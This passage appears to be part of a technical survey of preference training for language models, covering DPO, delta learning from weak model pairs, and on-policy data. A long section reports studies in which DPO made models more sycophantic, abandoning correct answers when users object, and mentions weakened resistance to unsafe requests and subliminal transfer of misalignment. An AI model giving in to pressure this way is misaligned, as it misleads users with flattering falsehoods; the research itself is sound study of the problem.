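| Two answers from the model itself | +4.00 | +4.65 | +3.65 |
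| Revision over the model's answer | +0.55 | +7.65 | −1.05 |
| Fresh GPT-4-turbo answer over the model's answer | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

On the mostly weaker answers, APO-down did best, as D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had predicted, while SFT on the chosen answers lowered the score by 1.95 points even at its best pass. But APO-down's lead over DPO was modest, and on a later version of the same benchmark it was only half a point. Choosing the best of 18 passes by benchmark score also inflates every method's result.

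The revisions and the fresh answers came from the same strong author but had opposite effects. A fresh answer differs from the model's own in tone, layout and length as well as quality, and a contrastive loss can use any of these to tell the two answers apart. A revision avoids most of these differences. Token overlap was 43 percent in the revised pairs and 24 percent in the fresh ones. SFT on the fresh answers raised the score by 2.45 points, so the answers themselves were useful, and the damage came from contrasting them with the model's own.

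### Weak answers over weaker ones

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that the quality gap between two answers, which they call the delta, can be enough to improve a model that already writes better than either. They removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model with a Chatbot Arena rating near or above that of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining answers and averaged the scores over eight benchmarks.

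| Model | Before training | SFT on the chosen answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Both models were trained on the same pairs, so the table also shows the effect of the policy's ability. The stronger model lost about twice as much as the weaker one from imitating the chosen answers (7.8 points against 3.8) and gained half as much from the comparisons (0.6 against 1.2).

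Geng and colleagues then tested the idea on a quality they could count, the number of bold section headings. Before training, the 3B model wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

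SFT moved the model towards the number of headings in the data, while DPO moved it far beyond the number in either answer. The controls with reversed labels and with no gap between the answers show that the increase came from the direction of the preference. But the DPO-trained model turned nearly every word into a heading. A preference for three headings over two doesn't show how many are too many, so the model learned to add headings but not when to stop. Most real qualities, such as politeness or detail, also become faults in excess.

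The final controlled experiment used general quality instead. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a smaller 3B model from the same family each answered 50,000 prompts. Training the 8B model to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3, although it never saw an answer better than it could already write. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 63.2, and SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. Chance might explain the 0.4-point gain. The 1.1-point difference between the two labellings is stronger evidence, since both runs used the same texts.

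### Two small models in place of a strong judge

Geng and colleagues next applied the idea to a full training recipe, Tülu 3. The original recipe used answers from models as large as 72 billion parameters, and scoring them with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but had Qwen 2.5 3B write all the chosen answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B write all the rejected ones, without a judge. They also tried two other pairs of small models.

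Over 11 benchmarks, DPO on the Qwen 3B and 1.5B answers raised the average from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 from the original data, even though GPT-4o rated the original chosen answers at 4.44 out of 5 and the 3B model's at 3.98. SimPO, a related loss without a reference model, also raised the average, to 62.4. With OLMo-2-7B-SFT as the starting model, answers from the same two Qwen models also matched the original preference data.

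The 3B model scored about the same on average as the policy it helped to train (57.5 against 57.2), but it was much better on some benchmarks, such as MATH (63.1 against 31.2), and much worse on others. With the individual benchmark scores, we can examine these two groups separately.

| Chosen over rejected | Average of the chosen model | Policy after DPO | Mean gain where the chosen model was stronger | Mean gain where it was weaker |
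|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | +8.1 (7 benchmarks) | +2.6 (4 benchmarks) |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | +8.4 (4 benchmarks) | +1.3 (7 benchmarks) |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | +8.7 (1 benchmark) | +1.7 (9 benchmarks) |

The last row leaves out one benchmark on which the chosen model and the policy tied. In all three cases the policy improved on tasks at which both sources were worse than it was, so the effect is real. But most of the overall gain came from tasks at which the chosen source was better than the policy. Part of this difference may be because the policy had more room to improve on those tasks. The original Tülu 3 data also produced its largest gains on MATH, AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA, which supports this explanation.

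The larger model in a pair can also be worse than the smaller one at a particular skill. On tests of resistance to being talked into unsafe answers, Qwen 3B scores 57.6 and Qwen 1.5B scores 71.1. Training Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer the larger model's answers lowered its score on these tests from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original data also lowered it, to 79.1, so Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts account for part of the drop.

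### How wide a gap, and between which models?

To study the size of the gap, Geng and colleagues paired all seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in every combination. This gave them 21 datasets on the same prompts, and the larger model's answers were always the chosen ones. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from one to five, and they measured the quality gap as the difference between two models' average scores.

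The policy's performance after DPO rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The dataset that paired chosen answers from the 1.5B model with rejected answers from the 0.5B model fell below this trend. Its gap was large enough, but the 1.5B model was far weaker than the policy. Once the model that wrote the chosen answers was about as good as the policy, using a stronger one added little. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the source model was stronger than the policy, and its benefit kept growing as the source got stronger. Even so, SFT on the 72B model's answers improved the policy less than DPO with the 3B model's answers as the chosen ones.

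Two of the 21 datasets made the policy worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen answers, and the rejected answers came from the 32B model in one and the 14B model in the other. Training lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answers. Geng and colleagues suggest that this likelihood displacement is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the policy's own, because the policy then learns to avoid good answers. Their explanation fits the one-step formula, in which lowering the probability of an answer that is better than the policy's average reduces quality. But it can't be the whole explanation, because training the policy to prefer the 32B model's answers to the 14B model's didn't make it worse.

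Unreliable labels may also contribute, because the larger of two nearly equal models often writes the worse answer, which makes a label based on size wrong. For the Qwen 3B and 1.5B answers, GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label 80.5 percent of the time, and replacing those labels with GPT-4o's changed the final average only from 63.4 to 62.9. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked size-based labels against known correct answers. Among reasoning pairs with exactly one correct answer, the larger model was right only about 66 percent of the time. In most pairs both answers were wrong, so the check couldn't rank them. Training on one pairing, which preferred a 7B search model's answers to those of its 3B version, lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a question-answering benchmark by 1.3 points.

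### Why the difference between two bad teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove that learning from a gap can work in logistic regression, a much simpler setting than a language model. The task is to predict which side of a plane a random point $x$ lies on. A vector $\theta^*$ perpendicular to the plane represents a perfect model, and every other model is also a vector. A model's accuracy is $1 - \arccos(\alpha)/\pi$, where $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between its vector and $\theta^*$.

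There is a student with cosine $\alpha_0$ and two teachers with cosines $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$, where $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$. Both teachers label each point. The student raises the probability of the better teacher's label and lowers the probability of the worse teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two changes cancel. Averaged over all points, the student moves in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}.$$

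The part of $v$ that points towards $\theta^*$ has length $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive however poor both teachers are. The rest of $v$ consists of the teachers' errors. Whether the student improves depends on how these errors relate to its own. The theorem requires

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\,\big\langle \tilde\theta_0^{\perp},\, v^{\perp} \big\rangle \;>\; 0,$$

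where $\tilde\theta_0$ is the student scaled to length one and $\perp$ marks the part of a vector at right angles to $\theta^*$.

The first term is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The second term measures how far the teachers' difference reinforces the student's existing errors. Suppose the student's emails are already too long, and the better teacher is more courteous than the worse one but also wordier. The student learns courtesy and becomes even wordier. If the wordiness outweighs the courtesy, $\kappa$ is negative and the student starts to get worse.

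Even a student that was better than both teachers improves with high probability if $\kappa$ is positive, there are enough dimensions and training stops at the right time. In high dimensions, $\kappa$ is usually positive because two random directions are almost at right angles, which makes the second term small. For a student with 80 percent accuracy and teachers with 70 and 60 percent, Geng and colleagues show that $\kappa$ is positive for at least 90 percent of teacher pairs once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

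The theorem guarantees an improvement, but not a large one. If the errors of all three models in this example are unrelated, the student's accuracy peaks at only 80.2 percent. Continuing past that point turns the student towards $v$ itself, which is right 57 percent of the time, less often than either teacher. If the teachers' errors align with each other but not with the student's, the shared errors largely cancel in the difference, and the student can reach 87 percent. This would favour taking both answers from the same model family. But real language models learn from overlapping data and share many habits, so a policy's errors are probably related to those of its teachers.

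### Reasoning models: Olmo 3 and after

In Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used delta learning because imitation had stopped working. The table shows scores averaged over ten benchmarks for a development version of their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and for the two models that wrote its preference pairs.

| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B (wrote the chosen answers) | 83.2 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B (wrote the rejected answers) | 35.1 |
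| Olmo 3 7B after its normal SFT | 70.3 |
| The same model after more SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 |
| The same model after DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

The result resembles the one on filtered UltraFeedback, but it is not a case of learning from two worse answers, because the chosen answers came from a much stronger model than the policy. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that imitation failed because these answers were still worse than the data the policy had already learned from. Much of that data came from two other strong reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and the team had removed many incorrect answers. If they are right, a model's benchmark scores don't reliably predict whether imitating its answers will help. The experiment still shows that a policy can learn from the contrast between two answers even when imitating the chosen one doesn't help.

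DPO raised the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 58.8 to 66.3, but lowered the IFEval score from 79.7 to 75.2. It also raised the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in up to 32 attempts, so it did more than make the model's existing solutions more frequent.

The DPO model kept most of its advantage over the SFT model after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. In a single run of 1,000 steps, the SFT model's average rose from 70.1 to 71.9 and the DPO model's from 72.7 to 74.1. Reinforcement learning also reversed the earlier drop on IFEval, where both models finished at about 82. DPO made the biggest difference on tasks that reinforcement learning did not improve much.

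For the non-reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues had a problem similar to the one with the 72B and 32B models. They updated an older recipe by using newer, uniformly capable models to write the answers and a better model to judge them, but the resulting pairs were no better than the old data. They then included an answer from a weaker model every time and used the worst available answer as the rejected one. Training on these pairs worked clearly better than training on the old data. They also found that performance rose and then declined as they added preference data, with the peak at a different amount for each task. Performance declines in the same way when the student in the logistic-regression model goes too far.

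Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested weak reasoning pairs more directly. Their policy was Nemotron-8B. For each of 16,500 mathematical problems, s1-7B wrote the chosen solution and s1-3B wrote the rejected one. Both are weaker reasoning models than the policy, and nobody checked their solutions. SFT on s1-7B's solutions made the policy worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it about as much as DPO on correct and incorrect solutions from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. Replacing s1-7B with stronger models barely changed the policy's results in mathematics but steadily improved them in science and coding.

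Another experiment by Lee and colleagues makes these gains harder to interpret. They used one model, Nemotron-4B, to write all the solutions, and built four sets of pairs according to which answers were correct. The policy's average in mathematics was about 71.1 before training. It rose to 73.0 when correct solutions were preferred to incorrect ones, but it also rose when those labels were reversed. Even with the worst of the four sets, in which both solutions were incorrect, it reached 71.9. Lee and colleagues conclude that the policy learns from the quality of the reasoning as well as from the final answer. That can't easily explain a gain from reversed labels, unless the incorrect solutions were better reasoned. Some of the improvement may come from DPO on mathematical solutions, whichever one the label favours. If so, the gain over the starting model overstates how much the policy learned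 from the difference in quality between the two solutions, and a policy trained on reversed labels is a better baseline.

### When one pair of models is not enough

The most recent challenge is from Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took the preference data for OLMo2-1B-SFT, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models, and rewrote all the answers with one larger and one smaller model. Training on the judged data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score from 38.75 to 43.55, while training on the rewritten data lowered it by 0.14 points on average across several pairs of models. Six other policies, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did worse after training on data from a single pair of models than on the judged data.

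During training, the policies learned to rank the single-pair answers far more accurately than the judged ones, but their benchmark scores did not improve as a result. Curci and colleagues argue that the policies had learned to recognise which model wrote an answer. If the larger model always writes the chosen answer, any habit that distinguishes the two models predicts the label, and more data from the same models does not remove the pattern. With a pool of writers, the same habit can appear in the chosen answer of one pair and the rejected answer of another. Drawing answers from nine models without a judge raised the average gain of one policy from 0.82 to 2.00 points and of another from 0.55 to 1.45. A third gained slightly and a fourth did not, and all remained well below the results with judged data.

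These results conflict with Geng and colleagues' success with a single pair of models on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, and nobody has explained the difference. The policies here were mostly smaller than theirs, and the answers came from different models. The chosen answers came from models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which were probably stronger than most of the policies. In the pairing that preferred Gemma 2 27B's answers to Gemma 2 9B's, even the rejected answers came from a larger model than any of the policies. The study therefore shows that a gap between two models is not always enough, but it hardly tests whether a strong policy can learn from two weaker models.

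### Does the quality of the chosen answer matter, then?

Geng and colleagues succeeded with chosen answers from a 3B model, which seems to contradict Pan and colleagues' argument that the quality of the chosen answers matters most and limits what DPO can achieve. Both teams started from the same checkpoint, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so differences in the policy's ability can't explain the disagreement.

On two benchmarks, the trained policy outscored the model that wrote its chosen answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the checkpoint scored 76.0 and Llama 3B scored 75.7. After DPO with Llama 3B's answers as the chosen ones, the policy scored 81.5. On AlpacaEval 2, Qwen 3B scored 17.8, and the policy trained to prefer its answers scored 36.1.

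The finding that the quality of the chosen answers matters holds up better, and much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of benchmark. Pan and colleagues found their largest differences on AlpacaEval 2. In Geng and colleagues' results, the policy's score on this benchmark also depended heavily on the source of the chosen answers, ranging from 15.8 with Qwen 1.5B to 36.1 with Qwen 3B. Its average on the other ten benchmarks ranged only from 63.6 to 66.1. The chosen answers will therefore seem decisive to a developer who looks mainly at AlpacaEval 2, but much less important to one who looks at knowledge, mathematics and coding.

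Geng and colleagues also found that the quality of the chosen answers matters most when the model that wrote them is weaker than the policy, and adds little once that model is as strong as the policy. Pan and colleagues' lower-ranked answers may fall into the range where quality still matters. Even so, DPO with the lowest-ranked of them as the chosen answers improved the policy on AlpacaEval 2, as one would expect if the contrast with still worse answers was useful in itself.

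With the gap between the two answers held roughly constant, Pan and colleagues got better results by improving both answers, whereas Geng and colleagues' policy got worse when both answers came from very strong models. The labels may explain the difference. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to rank the answers to each prompt, so the chosen answer was better at least by that model's ranking. Geng and colleagues always labelled the 72B model's answer as preferred, even on prompts where the 32B model's answer was better. Relabelling those pairs with a judge would show whether the strong answers or the wrong labels made the policy worse.

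## What else does a model learn from the gap between a strong and a weak source?

Besides quality and style, a large model and a small one may differ in how they react to a user who disagrees, and DPO on their answers can pass on that difference. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, by Blank, Ying and colleagues, traces one such side effect in the non-reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B. About half of that model's preference pairs compare an answer from Qwen 3 32B with one from Qwen 3 0.6B. The larger Qwen model gives up correct answers under pressure far more often than the smaller one, and the Olmo model did so more often after DPO than before.

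### Measuring how easily a model gives in

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of the truth. In Blank and colleagues' test, a model first answers a multiple-choice question from the knowledge benchmark MMLU correctly. The user then objects without naming another answer, for instance by asking "Are you sure?" or claiming that a textbook disagrees. The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of conversations in which the model switches to a wrong answer, averaged over 11 objections and 1,000 questions that all 49 models in the study had answered correctly.

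| Model | Sycophantic agreement rate |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 12.5% |
| After DPO on all the preference data | 31.6% |
| After the final reinforcement learning | 33.0% |
| SFT model after DPO on the Qwen pairs only | 38.1% |
| SFT model after DPO on the judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| SFT model after DPO on the Qwen pairs with reversed labels | 0.6% |

The main text of the paper gives 35 percent for the model trained on the Qwen pairs alone, but the detailed results give 38.1.

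The rise depends on the kind of objection. When the user named a wrong option, the SFT model switched its answer 97.5 percent of the time, compared with 96.7 percent after DPO. Of the 11 vaguer objections, one never changed an answer before or after DPO, while the most effective one changed 65 percent of answers before and 92 percent after. The model therefore already tended to give in before DPO, and DPO reduced the pressure needed to make it do so.

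### Why the ratio of the two sources' rates should matter

When one source writes every chosen answer and another every rejected one, the $W/L$ formula applies, with the two sources' distributions as $W$ and $L$. Suppose there are only two possible replies to an objection, giving in and standing firm, and the sources give in with probabilities $s_C$ and $s_R$. The implicit reward for giving in exceeds the one for standing firm by

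$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R} + \ln\frac{1-s_R}{1-s_C}.$$

The second term is small when both rates are low. Qwen 3 32B gives in 13.6 percent of the time and Qwen 3 0.6B gives in 0.6 percent of the time, so the first term is 3.12 and the second is 0.14. The gap in percentage points would be a poor substitute for the log-ratio, because rates of 50 and 37 percent are also 13 points apart but have a log-ratio of only 0.30.

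Strictly, the formula applies only to prompts in the training data, which contain almost no objections. Using it to make predictions assumes that the network generalizes the difference it learned between the sources to conversations it wasn't trained on.

To test the prediction, Blank and colleagues had nine models from the Qwen 3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families answer the same prompts. They then trained 15 versions of Olmo 3 7B, each on answers from two models from the same family. The log-ratio of the sources' rates explained 76 percent of the variation in the trained models' rates ($R^2 = 0.76$). The table shows some of the results.

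| Chosen over rejected | Sources' rates | Log-ratio | Trained model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B over 0.6B | 13.6% and 0.6% | +3.12 | 38.1% |
| Qwen 14B over 0.6B | 5.3% and 0.6% | +2.18 | 36.5% |
| Llama 8B over 1B | 44.9% and 24.2% | +0.62 | 22.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4% and 27.1% | +0.54 | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1% and 46.4% | −0.54 | 11.9% |
| Qwen 4B over 14B | 6.7% and 5.3% | +0.23 | 6.6% |
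| Qwen 14B over 4B | 5.3% and 6.7% | −0.23 | 24.5% |
| Qwen 0.6B over 32B | 0.6% and 13.6% | −3.12 | 0.6% |

The model trained to prefer Qwen 32B gives in nearly three times as often as Qwen 32B itself. Geng and colleagues saw a similar overshoot when a model trained to prefer three headings over two produced 81 headings. But a very sycophantic chosen source had only a modest effect when the rejected source was sycophantic too.

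But larger models in these families are usually more sycophantic, which makes it hard to separate the effects of sycophancy and size. Two pairings are exceptions, but their results conflict. In the OLMo 2 family, the smaller model gives in more, and preferring its answers produced the more sycophantic student. Qwen 4B also gives in slightly more than Qwen 14B, yet preferring the 14B model's answers produced a sycophancy rate of 24.5 percent, compared with 6.6 percent when the 4B model's answers were preferred.

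Across the 16 results from single pairs of models, including the original Qwen pair, the logarithm of the ratio of the models' sizes fits the data slightly better than the log-ratio of their sycophancy rates ($R^2$ of about 0.82 against 0.77). So the experiment shows that the choice of sources changes how easily the trained model gives in, but not that the sources' own sycophancy is the cause. Some ability that grows with size might contribute. For example, larger models tend to follow instructions better, and six of the 11 objections order the model to correct itself, try again or admit a mistake.

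Reversing the labels doesn't solve the problem, because it also teaches the model to prefer the weaker source in every other respect. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 56.3 to 39.3 percent, partly because 21 percent of the answers no longer contained a readable choice.

### Imitation explains less than half of the rise

SFT on the chosen answers alone raised the rate from 12.5 to 21.3 percent, slightly less than half the increase from DPO. Blank and colleagues also tried six other objectives that contrast good answers with bad ones, and all six produced higher rates than DPO: 32.4 percent for APO-zero, 33.6 for KTO, 39.2 for SimPO, 42.4 for IPO, 44.1 for ORPO and 44.5 for APO-down. The APO-down figure means little, because about half of that model's replies to objections had no readable answer. Training settings also differed between methods, so the order among the six isn't informative. But all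 six exceeded SFT by at least 11 points, which is better evidence that the contrast matters.

### A signal that no single pair shows

The preference data does not appear to reward giving in openly. Only 4 percent of it consists of conversations with more than one turn, and an automated search found 11 examples in which the user corrects a fact. In those, both answers comply with the user and differ only in quality.

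If a few thousand subtler examples caused the behaviour, removing them should reduce it. Blank and colleagues computed the average difference between the internal activations of the DPO and SFT models on the test conversations, then removed the training pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differed most in that direction. Dropping up to 60,000 pairs had little effect, although dropping 30,000 pairs selected by the same method had earlier reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63 percent.

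They also tried the opposite, selecting the pairs that should teach the most sycophancy. Logit-linear selection scores each pair by how much an instruction (here, to yield to social pressure) raises the model's probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Sycophancy was less than three points higher after training on the 25,000 highest-scoring Qwen pairs than after training on 25,000 random ones, and with Olmo 3's own training settings there was no difference. The method does work on Tulu 2.5, an older and more varied preference dataset. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO on 25,000 Tulu 2.5 pairs selected this way can transmit sycophancy or broader misalignment.

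The effect grew with the number of Qwen pairs used in training. A random subset of 10,000 pairs gave a rate of 14.3 percent, 50,000 gave 27.3 percent, and 75,000 gave 31.1 percent, about the same as training on the full Olmo 3 dataset.

A signal can be clear across a whole dataset even when it is almost undetectable in any single pair. Suppose the larger model's answers lean towards deference by one hundredth of the standard deviation between pairs. If the variation follows a bell curve, a single pair leans that way 50.4 percent of the time, so a filter can detect almost nothing. But averaged over 125,000 pairs, the lean is 3.5 times its standard error. This would explain why filtering failed, but nobody has identified what the lean consists of in ordinary answers about recipes or code.

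### Why judged pairs transferred less

In the judged part of the Olmo 3 data, the same model could win one comparison and lose the next. Suppose one model gives in 30 percent of the time and another 5 percent. If the first always supplies the chosen answer, the log-ratio of the chosen rate to the rejected rate is 1.79. If it wins only 60 percent of its comparisons with the second, the average rates for chosen and rejected answers are 20 and 15 percent, and the log-ratio drops to 0.29. Some difference remains because capable models win more often and also tend to be more sycophantic. When Blank and colleagues weighted each model's rate by the number of answers it had contributed, the judged data fitted the same regression.

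A test on another model, Tülu 3 8B, supports this account. DPO on the model's original preference data, which came from a pool of models and a judge, lowered the rate from 11.4 to 7.0 percent. DPO on the same prompts with answers from the two Qwen models raised it to 27.0 percent.

### Do the labels reward agreement?

The usual explanation for sycophancy is more direct. Labellers like answers that agree with the user, and training teaches the model to give them more. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. For a prompt that contains a false belief, let $p$ be the share of the reference model's answers that endorse it. Let $M_1$ and $M_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the answers that endorse the belief and those that don't. Under the optimal policy of reward-model RLHF, the share changes by

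$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)(M_1 - M_0)}{p M_1 + (1-p) M_0}.$$

If $M_1$ is twice $M_0$, a policy that endorses the belief 10 percent of the time moves to 18 percent, while one that endorses it 0.1 percent of the time moves only to 0.2 percent. A biased reward therefore has little sycophancy to amplify in a policy competent enough to reliably reject the false belief.

The reward's bias comes from comparisons between an endorsing and a correcting answer. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, endorsing answers get a higher average reward exactly when their log-odds of winning are positive on average. Endorsement can therefore win most comparisons and still get the lower average reward. For example, if it wins 60 percent of the time in nine out of ten pairs but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth, it wins 54 percent of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are −0.09.

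Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score, for each prompt, 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several sampled answers made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. The researchers suggest labellers may find agreement supportive or share the user's mistake.

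This mechanism doesn't fit the Olmo 3 data. Blank and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, rate agreement in all 259,786 pairs without knowing which answer was chosen. It found agreement in 5.9 percent of the chosen answers and 6.4 percent of the rejected ones. When exactly one answer endorsed a user's false belief, that answer was chosen only 10.6 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for a true belief. Shapira and colleagues' reasoning implies that such labels should make the model less willing to endorse falsehoods. The comparison is imperfect because the judge looked mostly at beliefs stated in a first message, while the test used objections to an answer. The Qwen pairs also had no labeller who could have favoured agreement. The mechanism may still matter where people or reward models choose the labels.

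### How much sycophancy comes from preference training?

DPO makes much less difference on other tests. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested the same Olmo 3 7B checkpoints on three benchmarks.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer after a rebuttal | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
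| Flattering or overly accommodating personal advice | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

The first test resembles the one Blank and colleagues used, but its rebuttals escalate to arguments and citations. The SFT model already gives in to strong pressure, so DPO has less room to increase that tendency. Yang and colleagues also found that, on average, the chosen answers lie further than the rejected ones along an internal direction associated with sycophancy. This is consistent with a diffuse signal, though the direction may partly capture a cheerful tone.

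In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) measured how far 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages abandoned their verdicts on moral questions under pressure. Most lineages already gave in before any post-training, which then raised or lowered the average. Preference training had a clearer effect on which questions a model gave in on. For the non-reasoning Olmo 3 7B, after accounting for verdicts that change without pressure, the SFT checkpoint's pattern removed 53 percent of the remaining error in predicting the final model's pattern, and the DPO checkpoint's removed 92 percent. Two models with similar average rates can therefore give in on different questions.

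### Larger models and other traits

Blank and colleagues trained only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, reproduced the rise in Olmo 3 7B and also found a rise in OLMo 2 13B and a smaller one in Olmo 3 32B. Whether the rise shrinks further in larger models is unknown.

They also prevented most of the increase in sycophancy without changing the data. They used the SFT model's activations to compute a direction that separates giving in from standing firm, and during DPO they penalised the model whenever the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one depended on that direction. Sycophancy stayed near the SFT level and the benchmark gains from DPO remained, whereas filtering the data or lowering the learning rate reduced both the sycophancy and the gains. The capability gains evidently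 don't require the sycophancy, even though the same pairs teach both.

There is less evidence for traits other than sycophancy. In Geng and colleagues' Qwen experiment, the model became less resistant to unsafe requests. This looks similar, but the prompts may explain part of it, and the researchers didn't repeat the test across many pairs of sources. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related effect, in which a judge with a hidden preference for one animal passes it to a student through its scores alone. Unrelated changes during training varied by 1.4 to 8.5 times the size of the transferred preference, so detecting it required paired runs with two different judges.

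## Should the answers come from the model being trained?

A developer with a set of prompts can have the policy write both answers to each one or reuse other models' existing answers. Answers from the policy itself, called on-policy answers, take more work because someone has to generate and label them again for every new policy. But they contain the mistakes the policy makes. If a policy tends to invent citations, some of its pairs will include a rejected answer with an invented citation, whereas a public dataset might include none. Training on these pairs also changes the probability of answers the policy often gives. Lowering the probability of an answer that the policy would almost never write barely changes its behaviour directly.

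The drawback of sampling answers from the model being trained is that a weak policy may produce almost no good ones, so few of its pairs contrast a right answer with a wrong one.

Chen, He and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, DPO's optimum doesn't depend on where the answers come from. If those assumptions hold, on-policy pairs can have an advantage only because data are limited and training is imperfect.

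### Which answers a DPO step favours

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, derive a rule for how the source of the answers affects a single update. It compares two win rates for each answer $y$, both averaged over the answers $y'$ that the data pair with it:

$$P_w(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big], \qquad P_{w,\theta}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma(\hat r_\theta(y) - \hat r_\theta(y'))\big].$$

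The first is how often labellers prefer $y$, and the second is how often the policy's implicit rewards predict they will. If $y$ wins a comparison, the DPO loss pushes its implicit reward up in proportion to one minus the predicted chance of a win. If $y$ loses, the loss pushes it down in proportion to that chance. On average, this gives

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat r_\theta(y)} = f(y)\,\big[P_w(y) - P_{w,\theta}(y)\big],$$

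where $f(y)$ is how often $y$ appears in the data. According to the theorem, an answer gains probability when its true win rate exceeds the one the policy implies, and loses probability when it falls short. An answer that wins 80 percent of its comparisons therefore becomes less likely if the policy implies 90 percent.

At the start of training every implied win rate is 50 percent, so an answer gains if it wins more than half its comparisons, which depends on its opponents. An email whose reward is one unit above its opponents' wins 73 percent of the time and gains. Against opponents one unit better, the same email wins 27 percent of the time, so it loses instead of gaining. With on-policy pairs, the opponents are the policy's own answers, so at the first step an answer gains only if it usually beats what the policy already writes. With off-policy pairs, a mediocre email can gain because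 the dataset's other emails are worse.

The factor $f(y)$ shows the weakness of on-policy pairs. If the policy writes an excellent answer once in 10,000 attempts, that answer appears in about one of every 5,000 pairs and has almost no direct influence on the update.

The theorem treats each answer's probability separately, so like Pan and colleagues' claim that unseen answers don't change, it ignores the parameters that different answers share. Kim, Bai and colleagues tested the theorem on 64 prompts. After one training step on a single pair, the chosen answer became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and the probability of an unrelated answer hardly changed. But a light paraphrase of the chosen answer also became more likely. After one step on all the pairs together, many chosen answers became less likely.

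### When fresh samples and pushing down helped

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studied the effects of on-policy sampling and of lowering the probability of bad answers. In its language-model experiments, a reward model trained on the original preference pairs scored the newly sampled answers, so the on-policy methods had no preference labels that the offline methods lacked.

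The first experiments used a toy policy that writes ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and receives a known reward. In one version the reference model rarely wrote the best tokens, and in the other they were roughly the ones it wrote most often. With the total number of samples fixed, drawing small batches often from the latest policy worked better than drawing large batches and continuing to train on them after the policy had changed. Training on samples from an outdated policy did much more harm when the best tokens were rare.

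In the next experiments, a language model's reward depended on the length of its answers. They tested on-policy sampling by varying how fresh the samples were in reinforcement learning, and tested the effect of pushing down the probability of rejected answers by comparing offline DPO with SFT on the chosen answers.

| Rewarded length | Best answers under the reference model | Fresher samples | DPO compared with SFT |
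|---|---|---|---|
| As short as possible | Rare | Better | Much better |
| Close to the dataset's average | Common | Little difference | Similar |
| As short as possible, with mostly very short answers in the pairs | Rare | Better, by a wider margin | Much better |

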